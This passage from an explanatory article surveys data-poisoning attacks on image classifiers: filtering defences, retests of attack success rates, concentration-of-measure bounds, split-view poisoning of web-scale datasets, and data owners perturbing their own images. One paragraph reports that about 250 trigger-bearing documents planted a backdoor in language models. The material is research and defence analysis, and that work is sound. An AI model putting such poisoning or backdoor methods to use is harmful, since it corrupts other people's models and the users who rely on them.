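| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

*SAGE* was the only one of these filters to find most of the poisons. The last two columns are harder to interpret. The nearest-neighbour filter removed less than 0.5% of the images, which shouldn't lower accuracy by nearly five points. It also left more than 90% of the poisons in place, yet most attacks failed. The defended and undefended networks may therefore have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The counts of poisons found are better evidence for *SAGE*, because they don't depend on how the victim was trained.

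After filtering with *SAGE*, no feature collision or Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. The filter was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. It was also less effective against clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%, depending on the attack.

The defender must already have found two poisons, which may be difficult. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons with altered inputs and correct labels. The filter also removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when the checked clean images were not balanced across classes. An attacker who knows about the filter could craft poisons whose representations differ from one another or resemble those of clean images, so that two confirmed poisons would give little help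 in finding the rest.

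## How much data must be altered, and does it work in practice?

Koh and Liang could often change a classifier's answer for one test image by altering one of 1,800 training photographs. The networks that ended up guessing had trained on data sets in which every image was altered. Together, these results don't show that altering a handful of images can reduce a classifier to guessing.

The table compares targeted and indiscriminate attacks. The targeted results come from a common benchmark that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built for *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, and the indiscriminate results come from Fowl and colleagues.

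| Attack | Images altered | Budget | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: Bullseye Polytope, victim trains only the last layer | 25 of 2,500 (1%) | 8/255 | The target image and the victim's frozen network | Target misclassified in 85% of trials |
| Targeted: the same attack on other architectures | 25 of 2,500 (1%) | 8/255 | The target image and a different network | 8.5% of trials |
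| Targeted: gradient matching, victim trains from random weights | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 8/255 | The target image and one of three architectures tested | 26% of trials |
| Indiscriminate: adversarial examples, CIFAR-10 | All 50,000 | 8/255 | The clean images, but not the victim's architecture | Accuracy falls from 94.56% to 6.25% |
| Indiscriminate: adversarial examples, ImageNet | All (over a million) | 4/255 | The clean images, but not the victim's architecture | Accuracy falls from 66.56% to 3.57% |
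| Indiscriminate: adversarial examples, a tenth of CIFAR-10 left clean | 45,000 of 50,000 (90%) | 8/255 | The clean images, but not the victim's architecture | Accuracy is 85.34% |

A targeted attack can succeed even when 99% of the training images are clean, because the target isn't one of them and few of them constrain the decision boundary near it. An indiscriminate attack has to change the network's predictions everywhere, and every clean training image makes that harder.

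Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the training set while keeping the altered share at 1%. The success of the attacks changed with no consistent trend, and the ranking of feature collision and the polytope attack reversed. A result such as "1% is enough" therefore holds only for the data set on which it was measured.

### Mixing in clean images

Someone who scrapes images from the web may already have clean ones. Fowl and colleagues therefore left part of each data set clean and compared a network trained on the whole set with one trained on only the clean part.

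| Share left clean | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, clean and altered | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Adding the altered images to the clean ones raises accuracy by three points when a tenth of CIFAR-10 is clean, and lowers it by 0.28 points when half is clean. Altering a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by less than one point compared with training on fully clean data. An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy much with this kind of poisoning therefore needs to control nearly all the data.

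The earlier two-input model of a shortcut behaves similarly. In the version with natural variation in both inputs, accuracy on clean data is 58% when every training example contains the added pattern. If a tenth of the examples lack the pattern, the best fit gives more weight to the natural feature, and accuracy rises to 72%. If half lack it, accuracy is 83%, one percentage point below the accuracy from training on natural data.

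The model's result is different when the attacker reverses a natural feature, as adversarial examples are thought to do. In the earlier example of this, leaving a tenth of the inputs clean raises accuracy only from zero to about 11%, because a weighted sum has to compromise between two opposite relationships. Fowl and colleagues' network reached 85.34%, so it must have done something that a weighted sum can't. It may have learned to treat perturbed and clean images differently, which would be easy if the perturbations push features far beyond their natural range. In that case, perturbations scaled down to natural strength should remain effective with a larger share of clean data.

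The amount of altered data doesn't cleanly separate the feature and shortcut accounts. Clean images in the training set were expected to make shortcuts ineffective, but they also make adversarial examples ineffective, even though those examples contain features of real classes.

The share of images altered within each class seems to matter more than the share altered in the whole data set. In a test on WebFace, a collection of face photographs, Fowl and colleagues altered only the images of the people they wanted to protect. A network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, or to 16% when the alteration was error-minimising noise. The network could learn to recognise everyone else from clean pictures, but this didn't help it recognise the protected people.

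### Retests of targeted attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. They asked whether the published success rates justified this fear. They first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the originals, with 100 trials each. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, the polytope attack in 88%, the label-consistent backdoor in 86%, and a hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%.

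They then changed one condition at a time:

- The original tests of feature collision and the polytope attack used an optimiser called Adam and no augmentation. With the more common stochastic gradient descent and random flips and crops, success fell to 51% and 19%.
- When the victim used a different architecture from the crafting model, feature collision, the polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor each succeeded in less than 20% of trials.
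- When they flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time.
- All four attacks became weaker with a budget of 8/255. Some of the original poisons had visible damage, including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

Success rates also changed dramatically when the pairs of classes were chosen at random. The original experiments had mostly used one pair, such as frogs and airplanes. Earlier researchers had also run only 30 or 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained models.

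Their benchmark holds these conditions constant. In the transfer tests, the victim takes a network pretrained on other data, freezes it and trains only a new last layer.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known frozen network | CIFAR-10, unknown frozen network | CIFAR-10, from random weights | TinyImageNet, known frozen network | TinyImageNet, unknown frozen network | TinyImageNet, from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
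| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

The label-consistent backdoor never succeeded in more than 6.5% of trials. The CIFAR-10 results for models trained from random weights are averages over three architectures, only one of which the attacker had used to craft the poisons. On TinyImageNet the victim had the same architecture as the crafting model, which may partly explain why Bullseye Polytope did so much better there.

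These retests are a reason to discount many of the early success rates, but not to dismiss the attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones are concerning. A success rate of 26% is high for an attacker who needs only one victim or can try again.

The high success rates against known frozen networks may matter more in practice, because many developers download a public network and train only a new last layer on their own data. An attacker who guesses which network a developer uses can compute the poisons on the same weights.

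Later attackers also improved on the benchmark results. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) changed gradient matching to match the gradient's length as well as its direction. With four crafting networks, average success across the three architectures rose from 33% to 45.67%, though success against VGG11 was still only 19%.

### Some images are much easier targets

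Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to alter 1% of CIFAR-10's training images so that a particular test image of an airplane would be classified as a chosen wrong class. It tested 100 airplane images with all nine wrong classes and ran each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but nearly 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

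To try to predict the difference without running an attack, they trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and counted how often a given test image was classified correctly across the 4,000 combinations of network and epoch. The airplanes classified correctly most often were misclassified after 47.28% of attacks, and those classified correctly least often were misclassified after 93.83%.

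The geometric view predicts this pattern, because an image whose predicted class keeps changing during clean training probably lies close to the boundary. The network's final confidence predicts the attack's success less well. In one comparison, two groups of airplane images both had a final confidence above 99.8%, yet the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the more consistently classified group and 91% on the other.

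The gap widens when the attacker can alter fewer images, as a test with dogs as targets shows.

| Training images altered | Success on consistently classified dogs | Success on inconsistently classified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Some of the apparent success on easy images may not be due to poisoning. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of test image and wrong class, the clean network already assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class. Xu and colleagues removed these cases when they compared wrong classes with one another, but they don't mention doing so for the comparison between 47.28% and 93.83%.

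The score is also less reliable between the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, the images with the lowest scores were sometimes the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues think their networks had too little data there to give stable scores.

They conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest images, since averages make attacks look stronger than they are. Success on the hardest images is the right measure when the attacker can't choose the target, as with the retailer who wants a filter to block one competitor's mail. An attacker who can use any of a hundred images will choose an easy one, so the average understates the danger. Even the hardest airplanes were misclassified in almost half of the trials, though in these tests the attacker knew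 the victim's architecture and training procedure.

### Beyond the exact photograph

Most targeted attacks assume that the attacker has the exact image the model will later classify. But a camera on a car never takes the same picture of a stop sign twice. Feature collision failed in most trials after a simple horizontal flip.

Chen and colleagues therefore computed poisons from some photographs of a target and tested them on others. In one experiment, the target was a particular car photographed from many angles. In another, it was a species of bird, so the test photographs showed different birds. They altered 1% of CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual, and trained the victim models from random weights.

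| Victim network | Unseen views of a car: gradient matching | Unseen views of a car: Chen and colleagues' attack | Unseen birds of a species: gradient matching | Unseen birds of a species: Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30.38% | 76.48% | 14.47% | 50.70% |
| VGG11 | 75.15% | 84.44% | 47.45% | 61.72% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.40% | 90.13% | 59.94% | 71.24% |
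| MobileNet-V2 | 67.03% | 81.87% | 37.47% | 65.26% |

Without poisoning, the networks output the attacker's chosen answer about 1% of the time or less. Poisons computed on VGG11 also worked on unseen car views 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 and 61% of the time against LeViT-384, which includes attention layers. A targeted attack can therefore work on more than one exact image if the attacker has several photographs and a larger poisoning budget.

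The attack still depends on how the victim prepares the images. When the attacker allowed for augmentation and the victim used none, success on the ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 34%. When neither used it, success was 79%, so the mismatch hurts the attack more than the lack of augmentation does.

Reducing each colour channel to two bits, or four brightness levels, cut the attack's success rate to 2.48% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three points. Strong JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 10, cut the success rate to 0.07% but lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Slight blurring had no effect. These tests didn't include an attacker who expects the treatment and computes perturbations that survive it.

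### One argument for both attacks

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that concentration of measure, a general fact about probability, implies some vulnerability to attack both at test time and during training. Experiments can only show that particular attacks work on particular networks.

In 10,000 coin tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. For any set of outcomes that isn't extremely unlikely, such as "at least 5,100 heads", changing a few hundred tosses is nearly always enough to turn the actual sequence into one from the set. The same holds for any long list of independent random items and any set of lists that isn't too improbable.

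For poisoning, the list is the training set, and each item is a labelled example. Take one test input, and call a training set bad if the learner misclassifies that input after training on it. Let q be the probability that a random training set of m examples is bad. The probability that a random training set can be made bad by replacing at most k examples is then at least

1 − e^(−k²/m) / q

To make this at least 1 − r, the attacker needs no more than

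k = √(m × ln(1/(qr)))

If the training set has m = 50,000 images, the learner misclassifies a given test image 1% of the time, and r is also 1%, then k is about 679. Replacing that many images, or 1.4% of the training set, is enough to raise the error on that test image from 1% to at least 99%. Because k grows with the square root of m, an attacker facing 100 times as much data must replace ten times as many images, which is a tenth of the original percentage.

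For adversarial examples, the list is the test input, the items are its values, and the bad set contains every input that the trained classifier gets wrong. If images had 3,072 independent values and the classifier misclassified 1% of them, changing at most 168 values per image would be enough to make it misclassify 99%. Real pixels aren't independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this way.

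The theorem is limited as a statement about clean-label poisoning. It assumes a deterministic learner, independent training examples, and an attacker who sees the entire training set before choosing what to replace. The attacker replaces examples with entirely different, correctly labeled ones, rather than slightly altering the originals. The proof also lets the attacker pick a nearby bad training set without showing how to find one. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks, but these may still be impractical if each check requires training a network.

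The theorem also gives no guarantee when q is zero, which happens if the learner classifies a test input correctly for every possible training set. This is loosely related to Xu and colleagues' finding that consistently classified images are harder to poison, although they varied the starting weights and the stage of training rather than the training set.

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies how well a learner can do when the poison is correctly labelled. The points on a line give a simple case in which a learner can do well, provided that the attacker can only add correctly labelled points and the learner puts the boundary halfway between the nearest points of opposite classes. With A at 0, 1 and 2 and B at 6, 7 and 8, added points can move the boundary only within the gap between 2 and 6. The attacker can't change how a test input outside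 that gap is classified, however many points they add.

The gap also matters less as the training set grows. If m training points and one test point are drawn at random from the same source, the test point falls in the gap only if it is closer to the true boundary than every training point on its side. At most one point on each side can be the closest, so the chance of this is at most 2/(m + 1). In more dimensions, this argument is not enough, because added points can tilt the boundary as well as shift it.

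### Exact answers for very small models

The concentration theorem applies to models of any size but doesn't cover small perturbations. The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 can cover them, but so far only for very small models.

The solver receives a single problem in which each training example i has a switch sᵢ that is 0 or 1. Each altered input value must lie between xᵢ − εsᵢ and xᵢ + εsᵢ, and at most n switches can be 1. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage holds for all attacks within the budget. If an attack does as much damage as the upper limit allows, that limit is the exact maximum. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still valid but may be higher than the true maximum.

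| Data set | Training examples | Input values | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 4 | Replace up to 8 examples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | Change up to 50 labels by at most 0.5 |
| Halfmoons (artificial points) | 100 | 2, expanded to 9 | Flip labels |

None of the experiments on these one-layer models tested a clean-label attack with small input changes, even though the equations allow for one. The guarantees hold only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training examples, both known to the attacker. Earlier methods that compute looser limits could guarantee only 0% accuracy in these experiments. For now, the method is mainly useful for showing what the worst attack looks like and how far the looser limits are from it.

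### Images fetched from the web

An attacker first has to get altered data into someone's training set. Some developers train on emails or files that users send them, and others collect pictures from public websites. Very large image collections offer another route, because their publishers often distribute only a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and anyone training on the collection has to download the images from those addresses.

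*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes how an attacker can exploit the delay between listing images and downloading them. Some of the listed websites have since closed, and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a name can put a new image at the old address, but the caption stays the same because it is stored in the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning and found that an attacker could use it to control a modest share of the data in many popular collections.

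According to *SAGE*, researchers showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. That is a fifth of the share that Geiping and colleagues altered in ImageNet, but it amounts to about 40,000 images. For 400 million examples, with q and r at 1%, the concentration formula gives a similar number, about 61,000. But the formula is for an attacker who can replace any example, whereas someone who buys domain names can change only the images at those addresses.

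An attacker therefore has a way to alter training images, but it is much less clear what invisible changes would achieve at this scale. The clean-label experiments described above used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet or ImageNet, and networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG16. We can't extrapolate their results to models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, since even on small data sets success didn't vary consistently with size. An attacker who controls a web address may also have little reason to hide the change, because nobody inspects so many images by eye.

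The more pressing gap in the evidence concerns developers who adapt a large public model to their own small data set. Bullseye Polytope succeeded against known frozen networks, which suggests that these developers could be vulnerable, but those networks had been trained on CIFAR-100 or half of TinyImageNet. A useful experiment would alter 1% of a few thousand images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and then use the full set to train a new last layer on a large, frozen public vision model.

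Results on language models don't fill this gap. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. But those documents openly contained a trigger phrase, and the attacker later had to include it in the model's input to activate the backdoor.

### Owners who alter their own images

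Indiscriminate poisoning requires control of nearly all the data, which an attacker rarely has but the data's owner normally does. A social media company could keep the original photographs for its own models and publish only altered copies, which would be useless for training to anyone who scraped them. In research on this use, the perturbation is considered the defence, and training a good model on the altered images is considered the attack.

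The results on mixtures look quite favourable for this purpose, because the owner only needs to make the altered images not worth taking, not to ruin the scraper's model. When a tenth of CIFAR-10 is clean, adding the other 45,000 images raises accuracy by 12.3 points if they are unaltered but by only 3.0 points if they are altered. When a fifth is clean, adding the rest raises accuracy by 6.7 points if unaltered and 0.3 points if altered. A scraper who trains in the ordinary way would do almost as well without the altered images.

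The practical requirements are harder to meet. Fowl and colleagues' method needs a crafting model trained on clean data, which a company may have but a private person usually doesn't. They point out a different problem with error-minimising noise, which is computed for the whole data set at once, while a company receives new photographs every day. The synthetic and autoregressive patterns avoid both problems because they need no crafting model. But anyone with older, unaltered photographs of the same person could still train a classifier on those.

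Sandoval-Segura and colleagues doubt that data owners will adopt these methods, partly because they require altering a large share of the training set, for example more than half. They also object that owners can't change an image after publishing it, so the perturbation has to withstand every method that scrapers develop later. Adversarial training already works against most altered versions of CIFAR-10.

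One proposal is to "lock" a data set by adding the same pattern to every image of a class, which is meant to ensure that only someone who knows the exact patterns can remove them. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove patterns of this kind with orthogonal projection, and they warn that such locks can give data owners a false sense of security.

Sturdier perturbations, such as those of Liu and colleagues, don't solve the problem of images that are already public. Retraining the last layer can also make some poisoned networks useful again, so a model's low accuracy doesn't prove that an owner has kept a picture's content out of the model.
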